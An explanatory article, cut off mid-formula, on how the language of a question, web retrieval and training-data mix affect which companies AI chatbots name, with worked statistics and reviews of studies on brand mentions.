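# How the Language of a Question and of Training Data Affects Which Companies, People and Products AI Chatbots Name

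## How a chatbot comes to name a company, person or product

The companies that an AI chatbot recommends depend in part on the language of the question. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for accounting software for freelancers six times in Norwegian and six times in English, all from one internet connection in Oslo. The Norwegian answers all named the Norwegian products Fiken, Tripletex and Conta, while the English answers all named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave, and only one of them also mentioned Fiken.

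ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models ("models" for short), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The query language is the language the user asks in. A representation gap exists when the same question brings up a company, person or product more often in one language than in another. Much of the research concerns brands, and it distinguishes local brands, which are known mainly in their home country or region, from global brands, which are sold and widely known in many countries. A company's home language is the main language of the country where it has its headquarters, so Fiken's is Norwegian. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the subject. Żatuchin, for example, discloses in the paper that he is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers.

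### How many people ask

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of the active users on its individual plans write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. An English-only test therefore shows the answers that fewer than half of those users get.

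In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults conducted in February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about half use chatbots and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose.

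It is less certain how many of these people want advice on what to buy, and two American surveys from late 2026 point in opposite directions. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, found that 49% of consumers planned to use AI to help with holiday purchases (Bennett, 2026, *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots*). Bank of America found that 72% of Americans did not plan to use it for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year before (Sataua, 2026, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*). In the same survey, 17% planned to use it to compare prices or deals and 14% to look for gift ideas. Even 17% of American adults would be tens of millions of people. Both surveys asked about intentions, and gifts differ from other purchases. Of those who did not plan to use AI, 37% told Bank of America that it takes away the personal side of giving, an objection that hardly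 applies to business purchases such as accounting software.

Shops also run their own assistants. Amazon says more than 400 million customers used its Alexa for Shopping within twelve months, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers do much shopping through outside AI agents yet. He has an interest in that view, because Amazon had blocked Meta's agent from its site about a month earlier.

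Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, collected shopping requests from AI forums on Reddit in August 2025 and sorted them into fourteen kinds. Most of the requests were about what to buy, when to buy it and how the options compare, and users expected a chatbot to give them a shortlist with reasons. AI enthusiasts on Reddit are not representative of shoppers in general, but chatbots do answer in this form.

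### From training text to a name

A model produces text one piece at a time. The pieces, or tokens, are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns every possible next token a probability, given all the text so far, the question included. For a name made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability that an answer begins with it is the product of the steps:

P(name | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

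A chatbot usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, which is why one question can bring different names on different tries.

The probabilities come from the training data, the text the model learned from before anyone used it. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the developers run the model over this text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. If reviews and forum posts about running shoes keep mentioning Nike, Nike becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about running shoes, without anyone drawing up a list of companies. A model's stored knowledge is what it can say from training alone, without looking anything up.

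The query language enters the formula as part of the question. A Norwegian question is a different string of tokens from its English translation, and the Norwegian words for accounting software occur mostly in texts by Norwegians about products sold in Norway. These texts should make Fiken more probable after a Norwegian question than after an English one. However, models carry over part of what they learn in one language to others, and how much carries over for a given name must be measured. The amount of text in each language also matters. The web has far more text in English than in any other language, while a low-resource language, one with little digital text available for training and search, gives a model few chances to learn local names.

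Later stages of training also change which of the probable names a chatbot gives, so the answer does not depend only on how often each name appears in the training text. For *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short English questions about 42 kinds of product and service. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick. The most common pick differed from the most common name in 26 of the 42 categories, and it was usually a smaller or more specialist brand.

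To find where this preference arises, Parikh examined three open model families whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. After pretraining, the models already associated certain brands with advice. One model at this stage continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries, and continued a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10 of 20. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to answer questions, and it mostly didn't change which brand the model chose. Direct preference optimization, in which developers show the model pairs of answers and mark one of each pair as better, then raised the probability of the favoured brand over the better-known one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training pairs rarely mention these brands. Among 260,000 pairs for one family, the better answer named the favoured brand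 three times.

Parikh suspects that this preference comes from the other AI models that judge which answer is better. The evidence for this is thin. In the one family with a single judge, the choice moved 8 points towards the brand that the judge recommends, and all three families come from one laboratory. Still, the result weakens the idea that chatbots simply name the brand with the most mentions. The questions were in English and named no country, yet the most common bank, mobile carrier and supermarket in the answers were all American (Chase, Verizon and Walmart).

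Another common explanation is popularity bias, a tendency to name well-known things more often than their merits or market share would justify. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, with web search switched off so that the models could use only stored knowledge. They asked six models for brands in five product categories, 40 times each, and compared the 1,200 lists with independent data on the brands. A brand's prominence in consumers' minds was a poor predictor of its place in the lists. Its Google search volume was a better predictor, though something else may explain the correlation. Several large American brands never appeared, including Craftsman for cordless drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets.

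The models had learned these names. When Malthouse and colleagues described a realistic buyer and that buyer's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When they used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the shares rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. A model can thus have learned a name and still omit it until the question contains the right cue. The language of the question may well be such a cue. If so, an Estonian firm's absence from an English answer is only weak evidence that the model hasn't learned of it.

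### When the chatbot looks things up

Many chatbots can also use retrieval, which means searching the web or another collection for material to give the model before it answers. The model, or software around it, turns the user's question into one or more search phrases, and a search engine returns pages. The software adds passages from those pages to the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. In the formula above, the passages become part of the input to the right of the bar. A name that was improbable from training alone can become very probable once three of the retrieved pages recommend it.

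Language can affect the result at several points in this process. The chatbot may search in the user's language or in English. The search engine may favour pages in that language, and for a small language it may find few pages that compare suppliers. If the pages it finds are in several languages, the model may draw more on some languages than on others.

A chatbot that can search the web may not do so. Parikh gave one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, access to web search and asked it the recommendation questions in all 42 categories. It did not search in any of them, and its picks largely matched those of the models without search. This was a spot check on very short questions, and a longer request that mentions prices or a place might well trigger a search. Researchers therefore have to verify that a chatbot searched before attributing a name in its answer to web pages.

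Merchants can also supply names directly. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an arrangement in which shops send the company feeds of their products and promotions, and ChatGPT shows products side by side with prices, reviews and features. Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot were among the first large retailers to join. Products from shops on the sales platform Shopify are included without further work by the merchant. Sellers outside these channels depend on training data and the open web to be named.

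### A short list with no second page

A search engine ranks existing pages, and users can keep scrolling through them. A chatbot writes a single answer, and in Parikh's experiment the typical recommendation list held four brands. Malthouse and colleagues call such a list a "generated set", by analogy with the "consideration set" in consumer research, which is the few brands a buyer seriously considers. Buyers used to put that set together from memory, shop shelves and search results. When a chatbot does it for them, they may never compare the brands it leaves out.

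The user can ask for more names or open the sources, though few seem to open the sources. Chen and Chen cite a Pew study of real Google searches in which people clicked on a result in 8% of searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of the searches that had one. The study covered searches of every kind, so the figures for shopping could differ.

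A company also can't easily tell when a chatbot leaves it out. A manufacturer can look at a shop's shelves or check its own rank on a search results page, but to learn how often a chatbot names it, it has to ask the same question many times in each language its customers use.

### Four causes that usually act together

A person in Oslo and a person in Chicago may get different names for several reasons. One is the language of the question. Another is the exit IP, the internet address from which the service infers the user's country. That country may not match the language of the question. When Żatuchin asked ChatGPT a question in Turkish from a Berlin connection, it answered in Turkish but named mostly German suppliers. A third reason is the mix of languages in the training data, which developers fix before anyone asks a question and which differs from model to model. The fourth is the languages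 of the pages the chatbot retrieves, which can change from one day to the next.

In everyday use, all four explanations predict the same names. A Norwegian freelancer, for example, writes in Norwegian, from a Norwegian address, using words that appeared mostly in Norwegian text in the model's training data, and any search is likely to return Norwegian pages. Any of the four could therefore explain why Fiken appears in the answer.

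Researchers separate these influences by changing one while holding others constant. They can change the location of the connection and keep the language the same, or the reverse. They can send questions through an API, the interface programmers use to reach a model directly, which gives the model no user location. They can also switch off web search, as Malthouse and colleagues did. The training data is the hardest to vary because outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model. They have to compare models trained on different mixes of text, or work with open models.

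Żatuchin's experiment separates the effect of query language from that of location, but not from that of retrieval. The answers from ChatGPT's web page had no citations, so he cannot rule out that the Norwegian names came from Norwegian web pages. A company left out because of the retrieved pages can publish new ones, or get others to, this month. If the cause is the model's stored knowledge, the company may have to wait for the next model.

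Unlike the other causes, the language of a question affects which names a chatbot gives only indirectly, through the associations in the model's stored knowledge or the pages a search returns. An experiment can therefore show that switching languages changes the list without showing how.

### Named, ranked first, described well

Studies also differ in what they count as success for a brand. The simplest measure is the mention rate, the share of answers that name the brand.

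A brand can appear in every list without ranking first. Malthouse and colleagues found DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi in every list of cordless drills, so all five had the same mention rate, but DeWalt consistently ranked highest. To measure rank, they scored each brand 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, with 0 for absence, and averaged the scores over all the lists. Parikh found that the brand a model gave when simply naming one appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was its final pick only 31% of the time.

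A chatbot can also name a brand in every answer but always describe it unfavorably, for example as expensive or poorly supported. Żatuchin's earlier study, *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), asks whether switching to a brand's home language affects how models describe the brand or whether they recommend it. The difference matters to a company trying to close a gap between languages, because more pages in Norwegian might get it named without improving a poor description. A company with an excellent reputation in Norwegian also gains little from it among people who ask in English and never see its name.

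## Measuring who is named, and telling real differences from chance

Researchers measure a representation gap by asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly in two or more languages and counting the names in its answers. But a chatbot rarely gives the same list twice, so lists in two languages may differ no more than two lists in the same language.

### The measures and their formulas

The mention rate is a simple fraction:

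mention rate = answers that name the brand / all answers

Suppose a researcher asks 40 questions in Estonian that concern Arvela, an invented Estonian maker of accounting software. Thirty of them ask about Arvela by name ("Is Arvela reliable?"), and all 30 answers mention it. The other ten ask which accounting software to choose, and four of those answers mention it. Arvela's mention rate is 34/40, or 85%, but most of the mentions only echo the question. The recommendation share leaves these out, because it covers only questions that ask for leading or recommended suppliers:

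recommendation share = answers to such questions that name the brand / all answers to such questions

For Arvela this is 4/10, or 40%. The home-language-minus-English difference then compares two languages:

difference = recommendation share in the home language − recommendation share in English

If Arvela is named in 40% of answers in another language and 10% of answers in English, the difference is 30 percentage points. A brand named in 95% and 65% of answers has the same difference, but most people who ask in English still see its name. A report therefore needs to give both shares along with the difference.

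The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two whole lists, A and B:

J(A, B) = names on both lists / different names on the two lists together

If the Estonian list names brands P, Q and R and the English list names R, S, T and U, they share one of six distinct names, so J is 1/6, or about 0.17. When two lists of equal length partly overlap, J is lower than the share of each list that also appears on the other, which is 2J/(1 + J). For example, two lists of four with two names in common share half their names, but J is only 2/6, or about 0.33.

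The index ignores the order of the names. A researcher also has to decide how to handle answers that name no brand. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, leave out a pair of answers if neither names a brand and score it 0 if only one does.

Researchers also have to decide which names to look for. A list compiled from the chatbot's answers omits every firm that the chatbot never names. Malthouse and colleagues therefore compiled their list of competitors mainly from brand surveys and market-share data. In a comparison of languages, the list has to include each country's local suppliers, or the count will miss them.

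### Why identical questions get different answers

A setting called temperature controls how much a chatbot's random draw of each token favours the likeliest one. If the model gives token v the score z(v), then at temperature T its probability is

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / sum of exp(z(u)/T) over all tokens u

If a model has only two names to choose from, with scores of 2 and 1, it picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.3. As the temperature approaches zero, it should pick the first name every time. At higher temperatures, one unlikely draw early in an answer can change the rest of the list, because each token depends on those before it.

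Even at a temperature of zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice tasks ten times at temperature zero, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. When they ran one small model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, its answers stayed the same. They suspect the variation comes from providers processing many requests together, though they could not inspect the commercial systems. The models are now old, but providers still have reason to combine requests to save computing power.

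Retrieval adds another source of variation. Schulte and colleagues used Swiss servers to query ChatGPT, Perplexity and two Google services in German, asking each question up to ten times. For runs less than 24 hours apart, average overlap ranged by subject from 0.32 to 0.43 for cited sources and from 0.33 to 0.48 for brands. Answers from consecutive days were at least as similar, so news and software updates cannot explain most of the variation.

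SparkToro, an audience-research company, found something similar. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries each repeated the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. MediaPost reports that the lists also varied in length, from two or three names to ten or more. The mention rate, which is the share of answers that name a brand, can still be useful, because a brand can appear in 80% of answers even if no two lists match. SparkToro found this rate to be steadier than the brand's rank.

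In his August 2026 experiment, Żatuchin tested whether the instability comes from the browser version of ChatGPT or from web search. He asked for the best software in six categories, six times each, in four set-ups: the browser version from Berlin, the browser version from Oslo, the API with web search, and the API without it. In every set-up, the top recommendation changed at least once on four of the six questions. The four were not always the same, but they always included accounting and human-resources software. The API without search was as unstable as the browser, so the variation can occur without either the browser or web search. With only six questions per set-up, the identical count of four may be a coincidence.

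According to Search Engine Land, SparkToro's Rand Fishkin left open whether tests through an API reflect what real users see. Here, the API's answers and the ones users see were equally unstable, but the API can still name different companies if it isn't given a user location.

### What six answers can and cannot settle

Suppose none of six English answers names Arvela. If the true mention rate is p, the probability of six misses is (1 − p)⁶. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.39, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 39% (the one-sided 95% limit). By the same arithmetic, six mentions in six answers are compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. With 30 misses in 30 answers, the upper limit would fall below 10%.

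Six runs can also make an answer look more stable than it is. A brand that is the top pick 90% of the time has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of coming first in all six.

A difference between languages can be convincing even when each count is imprecise. Suppose Arvela appears in all six Estonian answers and none of the six English ones. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split this extreme would be if language made no difference. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve answers name Arvela, and only two of them put all six mentions in the same language. The probability is therefore 2/924, or about 0.002, far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

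With six runs per language, a researcher can confirm only a near-total switch of names. If a name appears in all six runs in one language and one of six in the other, the p-value is 0.015. If it appears in two of six in the other, the p-value rises to 0.061, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Testing 100 brands at that threshold would also produce about five false positives even if language had no effect.

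The arithmetic above applies to a single wording of the question. Translating a question also rewords it, and rewording alone can change the names. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, measured this with OpenAI and Anthropic models that could search the web. When they repeated a question within a day, the recommended brands had an average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61. When they reworded it without changing its meaning, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for managing customer relations), the overlap was 0.29. Changing the region or the language reduced it to 0.14.

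The last figure reflects more than language, because that group also includes changes of country, such as "best CRM in the UK" to "best CRM in Germany". The repeated questions came from a different, larger set than the reworded ones, so the comparison between 0.29 and 0.50 is rough. Still, an overlap of 0.29 between an English and an Estonian list would be weak evidence of a language effect, because the lists from two English wordings can differ as much. A study that uses several wordings in each language can check whether lists differ more between languages than within them.

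### How many times to ask

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question per day. In their data, seven runs brought the standard error of a brand's mention rate, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, below 0.10. But for a brand that appears in half of all answers, the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0.19 at seven runs and reaches 0.10 only at 25, so seven is better read as a minimum.

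Żatuchin's *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) proposes a general procedure. Its first version fixed the number of runs at five for exploration, ten for confirmation and fifteen for rigorous work. The second version, of October 2026, withdraws these numbers because they were based on an analysis in which a step in the code had replaced the study data with artificial data.

The revised procedure starts with a pilot of about ten runs per question. From these the researcher estimates two variances for the number of brands in an answer: the variance between questions, B, and the variance among repeated answers to one question, W. With n runs per question, the reliability of the averages is

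G = B / (B + W/n)

A G of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in the averages reflects real differences between the questions. Reaching that level takes n = 4W/B runs, so more runs are needed when the questions differ less. For 250 different questions put to three models, B was 0.414 and W was 0.080, so a single run was enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, B was only 0.006 and W was 0.082. The formula gives about 56 runs in that case, but the margin of error is too wide for a reliable estimate.

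The formula is standard in the theory of educational and psychological testing. Żatuchin also tested it on three collections of repeated answers from other groups, on political attitudes and benchmark tasks. It predicted the observed reliability to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases. The formula applies to the number of brands per answer, so studying whether a particular firm appears still requires the arithmetic of the previous section.

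Detecting a difference between two conditions is harder than measuring each one reliably. In Żatuchin's simulations of one question and one model, a standard test with five runs per condition detected a large difference in the number of brands only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. Finding no difference after five runs is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

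### Finding the right names in the text

Software usually searches the answers for names, and its errors can affect one language more than another. Three of the Turkish suppliers in the August experiment have names that are also ordinary Turkish words: Kolay ("easy"), Mikro ("micro") and Logo. Żatuchin's software at first ignored capital letters and counted Kolay in four of six Turkish answers collected through a Berlin connection, but all four used the word as an adjective. Once the software took capitals into account, the count for Kolay fell to zero, and the count for Mikro in the answers from Istanbul fell from six to three.

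Capital letters don't always distinguish names from ordinary words, because any word is capitalized at the start of a sentence and German capitalizes all nouns. Short names can also produce false matches. In an earlier data set, Żatuchin searched for the accounting firm EY as a string of letters and found it in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, because "ey" also occurs inside words such as "they" and "money". After he required whole words and added rules for capitals and context, 437 answers remained.

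The opposite error is missing a name that is there. Volkswagen is called 大众 in Chinese, which is also the ordinary word for "the masses". A program that looks only for "Volkswagen" would report a mention rate near zero in Chinese and show a false gap between languages. Grammar can also change a name. In Finnish, "of Nokia" is "Nokian", and Nokian Tyres is a separate company. Malthouse and colleagues used a dictionary of aliases for each product category, with spelling variants, abbreviations, parent companies and product lines. A multilingual study also needs a dictionary for each language, with translated names, other scripts and grammatical endings.

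Some researchers use another AI model to extract the names from a chatbot's answers. Jack and colleagues used two models and counted a brand only if both found it. The two models' lists of recommended brands overlapped by only 0.65 to 0.67 for the same answers. Some of the apparent variation between runs may therefore come from the extraction rather than the answers. Checking a sample by hand in every language would show how much.

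### The 26.5% figure and its correction

Measuring how favourably an answer describes a brand is harder than finding its name, and one prominent estimate of the effect of language depends on such a measurement. For the first version of *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (2026), published in July, Żatuchin collected 12,933 answers about 20 Central and Eastern European brands, using three models, eight languages and fifteen questions. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, gave each answer a score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Żatuchin then split the variation in the scores into parts:

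score = overall average + brand + language + model + question + remainder

Each part's share of the total variance indicates how much it matters. Language accounted for 26.5% and the brand itself for 1.5%. From the same scores, he calculated that adding three languages to a basic design would reduce the error in ranking brands about fifteen times as much as adding five repeats. He concluded that researchers should spend their budgets on more languages and models instead of more repeats.

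The scores measure tone, so the 26.5% does not describe who gets named. The first version stated this and listed repeating the analysis with recommendations as future work. It also reported that 91.9% of the answers scored exactly zero. When nearly all scores are the same, the few exceptions produce most of the variance.

In November Żatuchin published a second version with a new title that limits the finding to automated sentiment scores. Most of the exceptions were in English. The classifier had rated 36% of English answers as negative (591 of 1,620), compared with 0.7% of answers in the other seven languages (77 of 11,313). Without English, language's share of the variance falls from 26.5% to 5.1%. Total variance also falls by 65%, so the variance due to language falls by about 93%.

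English answers may really be more critical, but the classifier could also produce this pattern by itself. Its developers trained it to judge tweets, and it cuts off long texts and does not check which brand a negative remark concerns. English is the only one of the study's eight languages in which it was trained to label sentiment, so it may have missed criticism in Estonian or Polish. The study's second version does not settle the question and calls for checking the classifier against human judgments in each language.

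After the correction, the 26.5% is no longer a usable estimate of how much language changes a chatbot's answers, or even their tone. The fifteenfold advantage of adding languages is also unsupported, because it comes from the same scores. Still, asking a question in English a hundred times does not show how a chatbot would answer it in Estonian.

The old figure still appears in Żatuchin's August paper, which predates the correction and cites it as the share of variance due to query language. That paper's own results are counts of names and do not depend on the classifier. By October, *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), from the same research group, was describing the result more narrowly, as the sensitivity of automated sentiment scores to query language.

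### Who produces the evidence

University groups and companies both study these questions, and some authors have ties to both. Malthouse and colleagues are at Northwestern and Boston universities. Schulte and colleagues are at the University of St. Gallen, and Schulte also lists an affiliation with Aurora Intelligence. Their studies provide measures and evidence of instability, but neither compares languages, since one used questions in English and the other in German.

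Żatuchin, who produced much of the direct evidence on query language and brands, teaches at a university in Tallinn, but he also runs Rankfor.AI and owns its parent company. The firm paid for the API use and the foreign connections in the August experiment, and it sells a product that uses the Dice Roll protocol. If answers differ by language, its customers have a reason to buy measurements in more languages, which the July version of the variance study favoured.

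Other companies have a stake in the methods. Jack and colleagues, who all work at Unusual, argue against how commercial trackers such as Profound, Otterly and Semrush count mentions over a small, fixed set of questions. In its study, SparkToro also dismisses products that track a brand's rank in AI answers. These criticisms may be right, and the repeated runs support them, but Unusual and SparkToro both sell to marketers.

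A researcher with a commercial interest can still count correctly, and open data let others check the count. Żatuchin has published the records of all 234 runs from August, so anyone can recount the names. For the variance study he has published only summary data, but he provides the individual scores on request. His corrections count in his favour, although the 26.5% figure stood for about four months before he corrected it.

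Replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence than a recount. All five data sets behind the Dice Roll protocol come from Żatuchin's research group. He found no public collection of repeated brand questions from anyone else, so he tested the formula on political questionnaires and benchmarks. Replication need not be expensive, since he estimates that asking three models 250 questions fifteen times each costs about $56 in API fees.

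## How training data shapes which names a model can recall

How readily a model names a company from its stored knowledge depends partly on how much of its training data mentions the company and in which languages.

### How much text each language supplies

Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that a non-profit organisation of the same name collects. The organisation runs a program that detects the main language of each page, and it publishes the totals. In the July 2026 crawl, English made up 40.58% of pages, Turkish 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%, as Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, report. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give the shares of 30 languages in the March crawl, including these:

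| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% |
| French | 310 | 4.61% |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |

A language with few speakers can still have a lot of text. Finnish has nearly 40 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic, so there may be more text in Finnish about a Helsinki firm's market than in Arabic about a Cairo firm's market. The program probably undercounts some languages in non-Latin scripts, as Burkert and colleagues warn, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

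Common Crawl is also a selection from the web. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* that English makes up only about 20% of the whole web and Chinese about 19%. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English, and asked speakers of other languages to send in the addresses of sites to crawl. A model's stored knowledge depends more on which pages were collected than on the true make-up of the web, because a model cannot learn from uncollected pages.

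### What developers train on

Developers filter the crawl, add other sources and decide how much of each language to use. Few publish the resulting mix. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models, released up to August 2026, against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two models met the criterion on the mix of languages. Meta's Llama 2 met it, but the later Llama 3.1 did not. The companies behind the best-known chatbots do not disclose the exact make-up of their training data.

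The available figures vary widely. About 90% of the documents used to train Llama 2 (2023) were in English. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose pretraining text covered 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text set aside for languages other than English. That share is unusually large, but an even split would have given each non-English language only about 0.02% of the total text.

*MrBERT* (2026) gives a full count of training tokens by language. MrBERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for tasks such as search and classification, rather than a chatbot. Its developers trained it on 6.1 trillion tokens, of which 67% were English and 8.6% Spanish. Norwegian supplied 6.8 billion tokens (0.11%), Latvian 5.0 billion (0.08%) and Estonian 7.8 billion (0.13%), which is one Estonian token for every 527 English ones.

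For models without published figures, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the mix of languages in the training data from the models' own output in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had each open model write 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens without a prompt, then counted the languages. All the models produced a far larger share of English than Common Crawl contains. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published figures (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). This checks only the order of the languages, so the estimated percentages are less certain.

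Developers who add public datasets may further increase the English share of their training data. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and data, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume and Arabic ones 0.2%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

### Why rare names are hard to recall

Each time a name appears in the training data, pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the name becomes a little more probable. The model uses the same numbers for everything else it learns, and billions of other passages keep changing them. Those changes may erase the effect of a name that appears only five times, whereas a name that appears thousands of times is reinforced repeatedly.

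Rare names are also at a disadvantage because a model often splits them into several tokens. Suppose it splits Arvela, the invented Estonian maker of accounting software, into "Ar", "vel" and "a". If the model gives each token a 50% probability when it comes next in the name, the whole name has a probability of only 12.5%. A well-known name may need only one or two tokens.

Recall also depends on whether the training text puts a company's name before or after its description. A page that begins "Arvela is an Estonian company that makes accounting software" mainly trains the model to continue from the name to the product. When someone asks for accounting software, the model has to produce the name from the product. Lists such as "the best accounting programs in Estonia are..." train that direction, but little-known firms appear in fewer of them.

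*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

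Models might recall frequent facts more often because those facts are easier. To test this, the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Current models recall many more rare facts, so the percentages are out of date, but developers still train models to predict the next token, so repetition still helps for the same reason.

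A model may recall a fact it has learned only when the prompt is worded in certain ways. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) asked two early multilingual models to complete differently worded statements of the same fact. The models' answers often changed with the wording in English, and did so even more often in each of the other 45 languages.

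### Why a fact learned in one language may not surface in another

Experiments on the inner workings of models suggest that they store facts in a form that is only partly independent of language. An Estonian page about Arvela may therefore help a model answer an English question less than an English page would.

A model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that represent the text. Researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to see which word the model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied this technique to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The intermediate layers first produced something close to English for words that carry much of the meaning, and later layers turned it into the language of the sentence.

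They also tried steering, which means adding a set of numbers to the model's internal state to push its output in a chosen direction. Steering worked better with numbers derived from English text than with numbers derived from text in the language of the question. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English-like state influences the output.

Models seem to recall facts by a similar route. In the models that *Paths Not Taken* (2025) examines, the middle layers retrieve a fact through mechanisms centred on English, and later layers translate it. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) instead describe the middle layers as a space of concepts that belongs to no language. They locate many failures in the last layers, where the model switches to the output language, so a model could have the right answer in its middle layers and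 still produce a wrong one. Bypassing the final layers' computations with a simpler step improved both accuracy and agreement between languages.

A model could therefore fail to name a company in two ways. It may have linked Arvela to the Estonian words for accounting software but not to the concept it uses when it processes an English question, so it never recalls the name. Or it may recall the name but fail to put it into the output language. The second failure should be less common between Estonian and English, because Arvela is spelled the same in both. It could matter more between English and Chinese, where Volkswagen becomes 大众. None of these experiments tested company names, so this is only an inference.

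*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) offers evidence against the idea that models handle every question through English. It compares answers to questions in their original language with answers to English translations. GPT and Gemini models did better in the original language in every language tested. Llama and Mistral models mostly did too, with Arabic as an exception. The paper argues that English did better in earlier tests largely because they asked about general knowledge, which is covered by more pages in English. That explanation suggests that models would do better on questions about local companies in the local language, since most of the text about an Estonian firm, for example, is in Estonian.

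Both accounts may be partly right, since a model can process a question in English-like terms and still depend on the question's words to reach a fact. Measuring how often a model can use knowledge learned in one language to answer in another requires facts it could have learned in only one of them. *ECLeKTic* (2025), a benchmark, approximates this with facts that only one language's Wikipedia covers. It tests models on these facts in other languages without providing documents, so they have to rely on stored knowledge.

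Two rates need separating in a test of this kind. Suppose a model recalls 80 of 100 Estonian facts when asked in Estonian, and 40 of those 80 when asked in English. Its overall success is 40%, but its transfer rate is

transfer rate = facts recalled in both languages / facts recalled in the original language = 40/80 = 50%

The model failed to learn the other 20 facts, so better transfer would not help with them. Wikipedia is an imperfect guide to the model's training data, because a fact missing from the English Wikipedia may still appear on other English pages. Similarly, a local brand has many pages in its home language and perhaps a few trade articles in English.

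### A worked example

Suppose a model's training data contains 2,000 Estonian pages about accounting software and 1,000,000 English ones. That is 500 English pages for each Estonian one, close to the ratio of English to Estonian tokens in MrBERT's data. Arvela appears on 600 of the Estonian pages and 50 of the English ones. A global brand appears on 40 of the Estonian pages and 200,000 of the English ones.

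| | Estonian pages | English pages | All pages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvela | 30% | 0.005% | 0.065% |
| Global brand | 2% | 20% | 20% |

As a rough approximation, let the chance that the model names a brand equal the brand's share of the pages that the model draws on. Let w be the weight that the model gives to Estonian text when it answers in English. Then

P(Arvela | English question) = (1 − w) × 0.005% + w × 30%

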